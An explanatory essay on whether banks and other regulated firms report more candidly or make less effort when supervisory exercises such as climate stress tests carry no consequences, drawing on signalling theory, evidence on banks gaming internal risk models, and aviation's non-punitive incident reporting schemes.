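# Candour and effort of firms when supervisory exercises carry no consequences

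## What an exercise without consequences is

Supervisors are the public authorities that check whether banks, insurers and other regulated firms run themselves safely. They test firms regularly, and the results usually have consequences, such as a firm that does badly having to raise money or change its business. Sometimes, though, a supervisor runs an exploratory exercise, a test whose results it says it will not use to set requirements or to pass or fail firms. People who run and study such tests disagree about how this promise affects firms' answers.

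The Bank of England launched an exercise without consequences in June 2021, the Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES). It asked seven large banks and building societies, among them Barclays, HSBC and Nationwide, to estimate the losses on their loans over thirty years in three scenarios. Governments act early on greenhouse gas emissions in the first, act late and abruptly in the second, and do nothing more in the third, where the world warms by 3.3°C. Large insurers also took part. In *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021), the Bank told participants that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements, the minimum loss-absorbing funding that a supervisor makes a bank hold. The losses a bank projected on its loans to oil companies, for example, would therefore neither raise nor lower the capital it had to hold, however large or small they were.

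A bank stress test estimates how an imagined crisis would affect a bank. The supervisor writes the scenario, typically a severe recession, and in many tests the bank itself does the calculations. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, calls this design "constrained bottom-up" in its *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022). Banks supply projections from their own data, using the method and scenarios the ECB prescribes. The supervisor then questions the numbers and compares them with those of similar banks. In its ordinary tests, the ECB may also add its own adjustments, or overlays, to the banks' projections.

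An ordinary test has stakes, meaning whatever a firm expects to gain or lose from its result, whether or not the supervisor has announced those consequences. Supervisors have traditionally used stress tests to set a minimum level of capital for each bank, according to *Stress-testing banks for climate change risk*, a comparison of practices across countries, and a bank that misses the pass mark must take remedial action. The bank therefore has a financial stake in a result that it largely calculates itself. An exploratory exercise keeps the scenario and the calculations but removes some or all of the stakes.

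### Two claims about how firms respond

Four terms describe what a firm can do with such a request.

Candour is the extent to which a firm reports the weaknesses it knows of. For example, a bank is candid when its credit team believes that many of its coastal mortgages will become uninsurable and the bank says so in its submission (the projections and documents it supplies).

Effort is the staff, data, modelling and attention from senior staff that a firm puts into the exercise. For example, a bank makes an effort when it looks up where its largest borrowers have their factories instead of using their head office addresses.

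Gaming means changing inputs, models or behaviour to improve the result without reducing the risk being measured. A bank that tries three outside models and submits the results from the one with the smallest losses is gaming, even if it reports that model's output accurately.

Chosen ignorance means deliberately avoiding looking for a weakness so as to have nothing to report. For example, a bank may decide not to ask borrowers about past floods because it would then have to pass on the answers.

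The candour claim is that, other things equal, a firm with less at stake reports more of the weaknesses it knows of and games the exercise less. The effort claim is that, other things equal, a firm with less at stake puts in less work and so produces a poorer submission. Both claims are comparative, so neither implies that firms are honest or lazy in absolute terms.

The candour claim and the effort claim concern different quantities and can both be true of the same bank, though people often present them as rivals. Let *s* be the share of the weaknesses in its loan book that a bank finds, and *r* the share of those it reports. The supervisor then learns of *s* × *r*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in a test with stakes the bank finds 80% of its weaknesses and reports half of those, so the supervisor hears of 40%. Without stakes, the bank reports 90% of what it finds, as the candour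 claim predicts, but it looks less hard and finds only 40%, as the effort claim predicts. The supervisor now hears of 36%, slightly less than before. If the bank had still found 60%, the supervisor would have heard of 54%, and removing the stakes would have been well worthwhile. The break-even point in this example is a search that finds about 44%. The supervisor learns more without stakes only if *r* rises by a larger factor than *s* falls, and showing that one of the claims is right does not establish this.

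The sum leaves out two effects that favour the promise. First, some of the staff a bank assigns to a test with stakes are there to game the result, and the supervisor loses nothing when they return to other work. Second, chosen ignorance lowers *s* when the stakes are high, so removing the stakes could lead a bank to look in places it had avoided. The effort claim holds only if the loss of diligence outweighs these effects.

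### Which consequences a supervisor can remove

"No consequences" is imprecise because a supervisor can give up at least five separate things, and it can give up some while keeping others.

The most obvious consequence is a capital charge. A supervisor can use projected losses directly to set a bank's capital requirement, or let them influence a wider assessment that affects the requirement later. Another consequence is a pass-or-fail threshold, with required action for banks that fail. When results are published by firm name, the penalty comes instead from investors, customers and journalists, who can now rank the banks.

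Supervisory findings are less visible, since supervisors often put these criticisms to a bank in private. Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve announces climate scenario analysis program*, a legal commentary, points out that in ordinary American stress tests supervisors also judge the quality of a bank's testing process, and may tell the bank of shortcomings without publishing them. Supervisors also compare banks' processes, and the commentary says these comparisons have led to "ever-increasing supervisory standards".

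The last is the use of results to calibrate later rules. A frank answer does the bank no harm today, but it may help to justify a stricter rule for every bank in a few years. One bank's answer barely changes the average in a large exercise, but it is a sixth of the evidence when only six banks take part.

Three climate exercises show how differently supervisors have separated exercises with consequences from those without: the CBES, the ECB's 2022 test, and a 2023 pilot that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, ran with six large banks.

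| Consequence | CBES | ECB climate test, 2022 | Federal Reserve pilot, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital charge | Removed | Direct charge removed; indirect effect possible | Removed |
| Pass or fail | Removed; no required action tied directly to projected losses | Removed | Removed |
| Publication by firm name | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Supervisory findings | Remained | Remained | Removed |
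| Use in later rules | Remained possible | Remained possible, at least as guidance | Not mentioned in the promise |

The three supervisors agreed on the verdict and on publication but differed in the less visible consequences. BBVA Research's *Europe* (2022) notes that the ECB published no individual results for the 104 banks in its test, or even totals by country.

The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) confirmed that the exercise would set no capital requirements. The Bank said it would give each firm its own feedback and use the evidence to help judge firms against a 2019 supervisory statement on how they should manage climate risk. It added that the exercise could inform future work on capital rules. That possibility remained open in the Bank's *Climate-scenario analysis and stress testing* (last updated September 2025), which reported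 that the committee responsible for system-wide risks was still considering how to build climate risk into the stress-testing framework.

The ECB attached more consequences to its 2022 climate risk stress test. At the launch, as Euronews (2022) reported, it said that the test was "not a pass or fail exercise" but that the results would feed into its yearly supervisory review, the SREP, which sets bank-specific demands. The ECB's *FAQs for the 2022 climate risk stress test* explain that qualitative findings go into a bank's SREP scores, which can affect its Pillar 2 requirement, the part of the capital requirement that the ECB sets bank by bank. The ECB ruled out only a direct effect through Pillar 2 guidance, a further cushion that it recommends on top of the binding minimum. It also scored banks from 1 to 4 on aspects of their preparedness and sent them individual feedback, which the ECB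 (2022) expected them to act on.

The Federal Reserve (2022) made the strongest promise, announcing that there would be "no capital or supervisory implications from the pilot". Its staff would still review the banks' analysis and discuss it with them, so the supervisor would know what each bank had done. The promise does not settle whether a bank can believe that this knowledge will go unused.

### Taking part by choice

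Voluntary participation is different from a lack of consequences, though discussions of these exercises often conflate the two. A firm may be required to take part in a test that carries few consequences, or may volunteer for one that carries many.

The ECB's climate test was compulsory. European law requires the ECB to run annual stress tests of the banks it supervises, and the ECB made the climate exercise its test for 2022. It required the more advanced banks to supply loss projections. Participation in the Federal Reserve's pilot was not mandatory, "at least, not formally", as Mondaq puts it. The qualification is fair, because a large bank deals with the Federal Reserve all year and might hesitate to decline. The opposite combination, voluntary participation with significant consequences, arises when a firm volunteers for a trial of a reporting rule that it will later have to obey. It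 can also arise when a company volunteers an AI model for government testing.

Whether an exercise is voluntary or compulsory affects what can be inferred from its results. Firms with good systems and little to hide have the most reason to volunteer, so if their submissions are frank and thorough, that may have nothing to do with the lack of consequences. A compulsory exercise avoids this problem, but it includes firms that would have preferred not to take part and may do the minimum.

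### What a low estimate can and cannot show

Suppose a bank reports losses of £200 million on its mortgages in a flood scenario, when the supervisor had expected about £600 million. The supervisor cannot tell from the figure alone why it is lower. The bank may have submitted a lower figure than the £600 million its own model produced. Two analysts may have spent a fortnight on the job and used regional averages, or the bank may have chosen not to buy a detailed flood map because it preferred not to know what the map would show. Perhaps nobody has records of which houses have flood insurance, so no amount of work would have produced a sound number. It is also possible that the bank's estimate is right.

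In practice the explanations also occur together. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of the Pilot CSA Exercise* describes how banks estimated the probability of default and the loss given default for each loan. For buildings, they needed details such as construction materials and insurance cover, and the Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights* lists both among the gaps that banks reported. Most of the six banks turned to outside vendors, whose proprietary models were hard to check. These difficulties suggest inability, but effort also seems to have played a part. The Federal Reserve's *Governance and Risk Management* records that most participants gave three reasons for not applying their full set of internal controls: lack of time, limited data and "the nature of the exercise". The last looks more like a decision about how much work the exercise deserved, and a reasonable one, since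 the Federal Reserve had agreed in advance to accept models that the banks had not fully validated. In Europe, more than 30% of banks told the ECB that the pandemic had made climate stress testing less of a priority, which also concerns effort rather than ability.

Inability can also result from low effort in earlier years. CBES participants had about four months after the launch to make their first submissions. A bank that had never collected the locations of its borrowers' factories could not do so in that time, but it could have started years earlier.

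An independent estimate by the supervisor would show how far a bank's figure differs from the supervisor's, but not why. The Federal Reserve made no such estimate, according to its *Executive Summary* of the pilot, and the ECB applied no overlays in 2022. Comparison with other banks has the same limit. In the CBES, the most cautious loss estimates for the same corporate customers were on average about ten times the least cautious, but differences in method could produce that spread even if no bank hid anything.

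A supervisor can learn more from records of how a bank reached its number. The Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) required firms to provide the board papers on their submissions and a record of the committees that had approved them. Firms also had to summarise senior managers' challenges and the resulting changes, and to explain how they had satisfied themselves that the work was accurate. If the board saw £600 million and the supervisor saw £200 million, the supervisor has found concealment, or at least a discrepancy to ask about. If the papers show that no senior person looked at the figure, this suggests low effort. Chosen ignorance is the hardest to detect this way, because a bank that decides not to look may produce no papers.

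It is also hard to test the effort claim by comparing exploratory exercises with ordinary ones, because supervisors tend to choose the exploratory form for risks that firms cannot yet measure well. The Bank of England listed several differences between the CBES and its annual solvency test. Besides having no link to capital, the CBES used thirty-year scenarios, included climate variables and required firms to use novel models. The ECB also checked banks' climate submissions less intrusively than it checks those in its regular tests. If the same bank submits weaker work on climate than on recessions, the cause may be the lack of a capital charge, but it may also be the thirty-year horizon, the untried models or the lighter checks.

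## The case that removing stakes makes firms franker

The claim that removing stakes makes firms franker rests on an argument about incentives. Most of the evidence for it comes from the models that banks use to calculate their own capital and the schemes through which pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes.

The argument starts from the premise that firms know more about their business than supervisors do. A bank's lending staff have met the borrowers, read their accounts and noticed who asked for more time to pay, while the supervisor mostly sees the bank's own summaries. If supervisors knew as much as banks, they could correct the figures themselves and candour would hardly matter.

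Removing the stakes also makes it cheaper for a firm to admit that it expects large losses. Suppose a bank must hold an extra £1 of capital for every £1 of losses it projects. If it raises its projection from £200 million to £600 million, it must fund another £400 million of its lending with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing. When the projection has no effect on capital, the bank can make the same revision without that expense and faces little more than an awkward meeting.

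The argument also assumes that misreporting has some cost of its own, since otherwise a bank would hide everything it could, however little it gained. Staff may refuse to falsify a figure, or the supervisor may catch it. Suppose that hiding *x* million pounds of losses costs the bank *kx*²/2, so each further million costs more to hide than the last, and that each hidden million saves it *c*. The bank hides losses until the next million would cost as much to hide as it saves, at *x* = *c*/*k*. Halving the stakes (*c*) therefore halves the hidden losses, and removing the stakes reduces them to zero. This exact proportionality depends on the assumed quadratic cost. If the only deterrent were a flat fine, the bank would hide either nothing or as much as it could, and a modest cut in the stakes might change nothing.

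### How precise a message can be

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed sender who can misreport without penalty to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

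In a simple example with invented amounts, a bank's true losses are equally likely to be anything from zero to £1,000 million. The supervisor wants to set a capital charge equal to the losses, and the bank wants the charge to be £100 million lower. If the supervisor believed exact figures, a bank with losses of £600 million would report £500 million. The supervisor would learn to add £100 million back, the bank would subtract more, and soon the supervisor could infer nothing from exact figures.

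A bank may still report truthfully if its report is less precise. Suppose it can report only "below £700 million" or "above £700 million", and the supervisor sets a charge at the midpoint of the reported range, £350 million or £850 million. A bank with losses of £600 million would like a charge of £500 million, which is closer to £350 million, so it truthfully reports the lower range. A bank with losses of £750 million would like a charge of £650 million, which is closer to £850 million, so it truthfully reports the higher range. It would understate its losses slightly if it could, but reporting the lower range would reduce the charge too far below the one it wants.

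The closer the bank's preferred charge is to the supervisor's, the more ranges the bank can credibly distinguish. The table follows from the same assumptions, with each side's loss proportional to the square of the gap between the charge set and the charge it prefers.

| How much lower the bank wants the charge | Most ranges it can credibly report | Supervisor's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £250 million or more | 1, so the report is worthless | £289 million |
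| £100 million | 2 | £176 million |
| £50 million | 3 | £126 million |
| £10 million | 7 | £57 million |
| Nothing | Exact figure | None |

Crawford and Sobel proved, under fairly general assumptions, that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. The result assumes that they reach the most informative equilibrium available. They might not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender has no reason to make them meaningful. Laboratory evidence broadly agrees with the theory. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as participants' preferences diverged. The receiver's decision also matched the truth less often, though this effect was weak when the gap in preferences changed slightly and much clearer when it changed a lot. A supervisor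 who reduces the stakes slightly may therefore see little change.

The bottom row of the table describes a bank that wants the supervisor to get the right answer, which doesn't exactly fit an exploratory exercise. A bank that is promised no consequences may not care what the supervisor concludes, in which case it has no reason to prefer the truth to a guess or last year's number. The promise itself doesn't give the bank a reason to be frank, so it needs another one, such as wanting useful feedback or employing people who prefer to tell the truth. A weak reason may be enough when the bank gains nothing by misleading the supervisor.

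In the model, the supervisor also cannot check what it hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second family of models, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In those models, high stakes need not produce silence. If a supervisor assumes the worst about any bank that withholds its flood map, every bank with a reassuring map will hand it over, and the supervisor can draw conclusions about the rest. But this only works if the supervisor knows that the bank has a map. A bank that chose to stay ignorant can truthfully say it has none. So the claim that removing stakes makes firms franker matters most for knowledge that a supervisor can neither verify nor be sure exists, such as a credit officer's private doubts about a model.

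### What banks do when their own estimates set their capital

Under international rules known as Basel II, many large banks calculate part of their capital requirement from their own estimates of how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate reduces the capital a bank is required to hold, so the bank has a stake in every estimate. Researchers can later compare the estimates with actual defaults.

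Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans to study the introduction of model-based regulation in Germany. Because the change came in stages, they could compare loans under the new approach with loans still under the old one, in which standard formulas set capital requirements. Banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues estimated that five to ten more borrowers per thousand defaulted than the banks had predicted. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often than the others, yet carried significantly lower risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a loan requires.

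A weak model could produce underestimates unintentionally, but loan prices suggest that this is not the whole explanation. According to the abstract of another early version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, loans under the new approach had higher interest rates despite their lower official risk weights. A bank profits from judging a borrower correctly when it sets an interest rate, but from judging the borrower safe when it calculates capital. If the higher rates reflect risk, some part of the bank knew more than its regulatory estimates showed. The rates could also reflect weaker competition for those borrowers, so this evidence of concealment is only suggestive.

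Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan, so they did not have to wait for defaults. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend jointly to one borrower, and each reports its own risk estimate to regulators. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it is not just the result of a few lenders that are always optimistic. It was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where an underestimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

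In an earlier version of their paper, Plosser and Santos found differences of up to one percentage point in the average default probability across a portfolio. Such a gap could raise the typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 ratio (its highest-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted lending) by as much as 33%, for example from 9% to 12%, with no change in the loans themselves.

Banks can disagree about a borrower without gaming their estimates. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used the same kind of confidential data and linked disagreement about borrowers to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. Plosser and Santos's result is stronger evidence of gaming because the lower estimates came from the banks that most needed them. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well, which suggests that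 those estimates contained less information. A supervisor could correct a constant bias by adding a fixed amount to every figure, but could not recover the missing information.

The evidence closest to an exploratory exercise comes from ordinary stress tests in the European Union. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the European Banking Authority's 2014 and 2016 tests, in which banks projected losses with their own models. They used the 2014 projections to infer how each bank's losses responded to economic conditions, then calculated the losses the same models would have projected in the 2016 scenario. The difference between that figure and the bank's actual 2016 projection measured the effect of changing the model.

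Suppose a bank's 2014 model would have projected losses of €650 million under the 2016 scenario, up from €500 million, but the bank reported €520 million. The model change has removed €130 million of projected losses. After allowing for changes in the riskiness of the loans, Niepmann and Stebunovs found the largest such reductions at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most. The reductions were also larger at banks that relied more on internal models for their capital requirements.

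Better modelling should not favour whichever banks the new scenario hurts. But the researchers' own errors could account for part of the pattern. If they overestimated a bank's sensitivity in 2014, they would also have predicted too large a rise in 2016, and the later figure would look like a convenient model change. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, Niepmann and Stebunovs nonetheless described some banks as "manipulating the results". They contrasted the European method with the Federal Reserve's ordinary stress tests, in which the supervisor makes its own projections and applies the same model parameters to every bank.

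The 2016 test, unlike the 2014 test, had no pass mark. But supervisors still used the results to judge how much capital each bank needed, and the Authority published each bank's results, so banks evidently had an incentive to improve them.

European tests were also useful despite gaming. *Back-testing European stress tests* (2017) inferred banks' sensitivities in a similar way, applied them to actual economic outcomes and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The predictions were good, and for the Union as a whole they showed no detectable bias by bank size or ownership. However, exposures appeared too low in countries whose banking systems had been weaker beforehand. This pattern fits the candour claim reasonably well, since accurate figures would probably have hurt those banks most, but it also limits how much candour a supervisor can hope to gain by removing the stakes elsewhere.

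All this evidence comes from banks with something at stake. It shows that banks with more to gain tend to understate risk more, and supporters of the candour claim extend this trend to exercises with no stakes. But if a bank's staff have spent ten years refining a model that produces low losses, they will probably use it even when the supervisor promises no consequences, because it is the model they have. The bank could then understate risk without anyone intending to mislead the supervisor. Extending the trend is safer for a new risk such as climate change, for which a bank may have no such model.

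### What happens when reporters are protected from punishment

Aviation offers evidence from schemes that did reduce the penalty for reporting bad news. In December 1974 a TWA airliner struck a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, says that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

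The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes violations, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Few people used it, and in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The current terms, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), contain two separate protections.

NASA removes from each report everything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. These protections do not cover reports of accidents or criminal offences, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

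The other protection covers the person. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- FAA enforcement had found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.
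- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reynard was directing NASA's reporting system when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which calls protecting the report "use immunity" and protecting the person "transactional immunity". He considered use immunity essential but thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity.

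*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an FAA scheme for reporting near misses that ran from 1968 to 1971 and initially offered immunity. The FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the scheme closed. Reports to a later scheme rose about tenfold when NASA took it over in 1976. The fall is better evidence about the effect of punishment than the rise, because the FAA had already offered to waive penalties under the later scheme before NASA arrived. The rise mostly reflects greater trust in that promise. Both accounts rely on congressional testimony from people who wanted to keep immunity, and Eisenbraun gives no counts for the earlier scheme.

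That testimony came out of a dispute over the drawbacks of immunity. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained in 1979 that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, during which the agency completed 324. He said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The FAA then narrowed the waiver so that a report protected only the person who filed it, rather than everyone involved in the incident.

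Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System increased after the change. By Eisenbraun's account, the system had been receiving somewhat more than 5,000 a year beforehand. Reynard counted over 297,000 in roughly its first nineteen years, an average of about 15,000 a year, and by 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. More air traffic and easier filing could explain much of this growth, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that candour requires complete immunity. They fit Reynard's view that the report itself must be safe to send.

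The content of the reports also points towards candour. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70% of them. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, reports that after the FAA introduced a separate non-punitive programme for controllers, their share of NASA's intake rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, and that NASA officials also saw marked improvements in candour and detail. Immunity alone cannot explain the increase, because controllers already had some protection under the older system. The new programme also came with a labour agreement and with local committees that investigated and resolved the reports.

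In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose what people had reported. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the authority. Parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made reports confidential and barred prosecution based on them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) gives the terms. A person must report within 72 hours, and there is no immunity for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Employers can still order retraining or withdraw someone from duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

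Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the law on non-punitive reporting and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that reports from flight crews, who already had an established reporting system, rose by more than 75%. The increase lasted, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year across all of Danish aviation up to early 2007.

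The effect of immunity is hard to isolate because the same law made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable by a fine. The air traffic control company also hired investigators, briefed its staff and gave reporters feedback. The fall after 1997 is cleaner evidence than the rise after 2001 because it followed a change in exposure without any new duty to report. It is a single episode, but it also shows organisations reacting. Christensen notes that airlines and other operators complained, and that the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

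Both countries' schemes keep penalties in place and let people avoid them by reporting. An American pilot who files a report gains protection against a penalty that may still come by another route, and a Danish controller who stays silent risks a fine. Firms can similarly earn lower penalties by disclosing their own breaches of environmental law. A bank in an exploratory exercise usually gets no such reward for admitting a weakness, so the aviation figures may overstate what a promise of no consequences would achieve on its own.

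### Whether more reports reveal graver problems

A reporting scheme could also fill up with trivia. Of the 980 Danish reports to air traffic control, 40 to 50 concerned losses of separation, in which two aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, and about 95% concerned something else. Total reports rose about 65-fold from the year before, while these serious reports roughly tripled from 15. That is still a substantial increase, and flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year.

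Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, encourages staff to report minor events. In *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored*, the company counts 2,029 reports in 2025, twenty times the number fifteen years earlier, and says that staff report every safety event "no matter how trivial". The total is therefore weak evidence of how many serious events staff would once have concealed.

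Minor reports can expose a serious hazard when they accumulate. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night whom controllers had directed towards high ground while flying at 3,500 feet, below the minimum safe altitude of 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. In Denmark, reports of aircraft straying onto runways led the authority to launch a safety campaign in autumn 2002. According to Christensen, such incidents in private flying rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The overall number of reports stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the fall was not due to people tiring of reporting.

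Small admissions add up to less in a stress test, because a bank supplies only one set of projections. Twenty admitted gaps in its data on building materials do not make up for one concealed weakness in its largest loan book. Supervisors can judge candour better by whether the bank reports the weaknesses that would matter most if the scenario happened than by how many it reports.

### From pilots to firms

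Most aviation safety reports come from individuals. Of the 8,846 reports that the Aviation Safety Reporting System received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, and private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the rest. A pilot who misheard an instruction faces the penalty personally and can fill in the form that evening, so the protection covers the same person who knows about the mistake and decides whether to report it.

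In a bank, the person who estimates a loss is usually not the person who decides what to tell the supervisor. An analyst may find that flood losses could reach £600 million, but a manager approves the figure, lawyers may review the wording and a committee signs the submission. The supervisor can promise not to impose a capital charge on the bank, but it cannot remove the personal stakes of an analyst whose manager dislikes the number, or of a manager who assured the board last year that the portfolio was safe.

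The airline that handed out blank forms shows that firms respond to immunity, though it seems to have wanted protection from enforcement at least as much as safety. Firms can also offer immunity to their own staff. GAIN Working Group E describes a scheme in which Alaska Airlines generally promised not to discipline employees who reported errors. The exceptions included wilful disregard for safety, repeated carelessness, and late or dishonest reports. A similar rule at a bank would give analysts a reason to pass on bad news. Without such a rule, the people who write the bank's submission may never hear of a weakness, however frank they intend to be.

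## The case that without stakes firms make little effort

A bank that intends to be frank can still submit something useless, because it can report only the weaknesses it has found, and finding them takes work. The argument that firms make little effort without stakes concerns the staff who do that work and what else they could be doing.

The argument starts from the premise that good submissions need scarce people. To estimate flood losses on its commercial mortgages, a bank needs someone who understands its default models, someone who can match loans to buildings, and a senior credit officer with time to check whether their answer is plausible. Other industries can face a heavy workload too. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas plants for leaks and then interpret four to seven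 million readings.

The same people have other work whose results matter. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two weeks of a modeller's time would uncover a mistake in the bank's ordinary stress test that is costing it £20 million of capital, while two weeks on an exploratory exercise would only improve a figure that has no consequences for the bank. If managers send staff where results matter most, the modeller works on the ordinary test. The exploratory exercise gets a junior colleague, a consultant and whatever hours are left, without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

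The premise that the two jobs compete for the same people is the easiest to doubt. A bank whose climate team has no part in its ordinary stress test loses nothing by assigning that team to a climate exercise. Where the same people do both, the hours left over may still be enough, since the argument implies that effort falls but not by how much.

### Competing tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled how rewards affect the way an employee divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In one version, the employee's cost depends only on the total attention spent, C(*t*₁ + *t*₂), and the tasks pay *a*₁ and *a*₂ per unit of attention. The employee will work on both tasks only if the next hour is equally worthwhile on either, which requires *a*₁ and *a*₂ to be equal. If only one task pays, the other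 gets no attention.

People rarely drop unrewarded work completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employee will do a certain amount without extra pay because some work is pleasant. When no task carries a reward, the employee works up to that limit and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the employer can just ask for the division it wants. By analogy, a bank might do decent work on an exploratory exercise in a quiet year, but very little if an ordinary stress test falls in the same quarter. The supervisor could then get more effort by removing competing demands, without attaching consequences to the exercise. The ECB may have done this, intentionally or not, when it made the climate exercise its annual stress test for 2022.

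Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages. In one of their examples, a homeowner could promise a builder a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure when the work is finished but not how carefully it is done, so the bonus would shift the builder's attention from care to speed. If careless work is worthless, the homeowner does better to pay a flat fee. A supervisor faces a similar problem when it can see a bank's projected losses but not how honestly the bank arrived at them. If the supervisor based a capital charge on the projection, the bank would assign more staff to the exercise, but some of them would work on gaming the charge. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that when people can manipulate the measure of their performance, the best reward balances the waste from manipulation against the extra genuine work.

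Unlike an employee with fixed hours, a bank can increase its capacity by hiring. Hiring made little difference in the roughly four months that CBES participants had for their first submissions, because few outsiders could have learned a bank's loan book in that time. Over several years a bank can recruit or train more specialists, so its capacity depends on whether it wants to pay for them.

### Pupils with money at stake

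The clearest evidence that stakes increase effort comes from schools. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) gave pupils at two American and four Shanghai high schools a mathematics test of 25 questions from PISA, an international comparison of fifteen-year-olds. PISA results have no consequences for the pupils, though a poor result may embarrass a government.

According to Gneezy's registration of the trial (2018), 447 American and 656 Shanghai pupils took part. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a group with money at stake. Just before the test, each pupil in that group received an envelope containing $25, or a similar sum in Chinese currency, and learned that every wrong or missing answer would cost them $1. The others took the test without payment. The pupils did not know about the money in advance, so it could affect only how hard they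 tried during the test, not how they prepared.

American pupils averaged 10.2 correct answers with no money at stake. A 2017 version of *Measuring Success in Education* estimates that offering them money added between 1.4 and 1.6 correct answers. Shanghai pupils averaged about 20.5, and money made no detectable difference to their scores.

The pattern of answers suggests that the Americans tried harder and did not just guess more. Those without money at stake left many questions blank towards the end. The money raised the share of questions pupils attempted in the second half by about ten percentage points, and the share of attempted questions they got right by about four. Gneezy and colleagues calculated that a similar improvement on the real test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking, though two schools are weak evidence for a national estimate.

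Paying the weakest American pupils did little to raise their scores. They attempted more questions, but probably did not know the material. Similarly, a bank with no record of what its borrowers' buildings are made of will not be able to compile one by the deadline, even if the stakes are higher.

The researchers could mark the pupils' answers, so the money rewarded being right. But no supervisor can mark a bank's projection of its losses over thirty years, and a bank in an ordinary stress test benefits from a low figure whether or not it is right. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people work harder when something depends on the result, but some of a bank's extra work may go into gaming the test.

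The surprise also meant that the experiment tested only twenty-five minutes of concentration. Most of a bank's work for an exercise is collecting data and building models beforehand, so stakes that it knows about a year ahead could have a larger effect than the envelopes did.

The difference between the two countries is a reason for supervisors to be cautious when comparing banks, because a ranking based on a test without stakes partly reflects how hard each participant tried. Trying harder improves a student's result in a school test, but it may make a bank look worse in an exploratory exercise, since a bank that searches its loan book thoroughly is likely to find more losses than one that doesn't.

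### Why a firm might choose not to look

Firms sometimes have reason to fear what an exercise will reveal. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) ask why firms seem to check their own compliance with environmental law less often than they should. The usual explanation is that firms expect others to use the findings against them. A disgruntled employee may pass on a report, a court may order a loyal employee to testify, and an opponent in a later lawsuit may obtain the files.

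Past cases give firms grounds for this fear. In their later paper, Pfaff and Sanchirico mention the well-known case of Coors, the Colorado brewer, which was one of several firms that went to regulators after discovering that practices they had thought innocuous were causing illegal emissions. The firms received significant fines for violations the regulators might never have found themselves.

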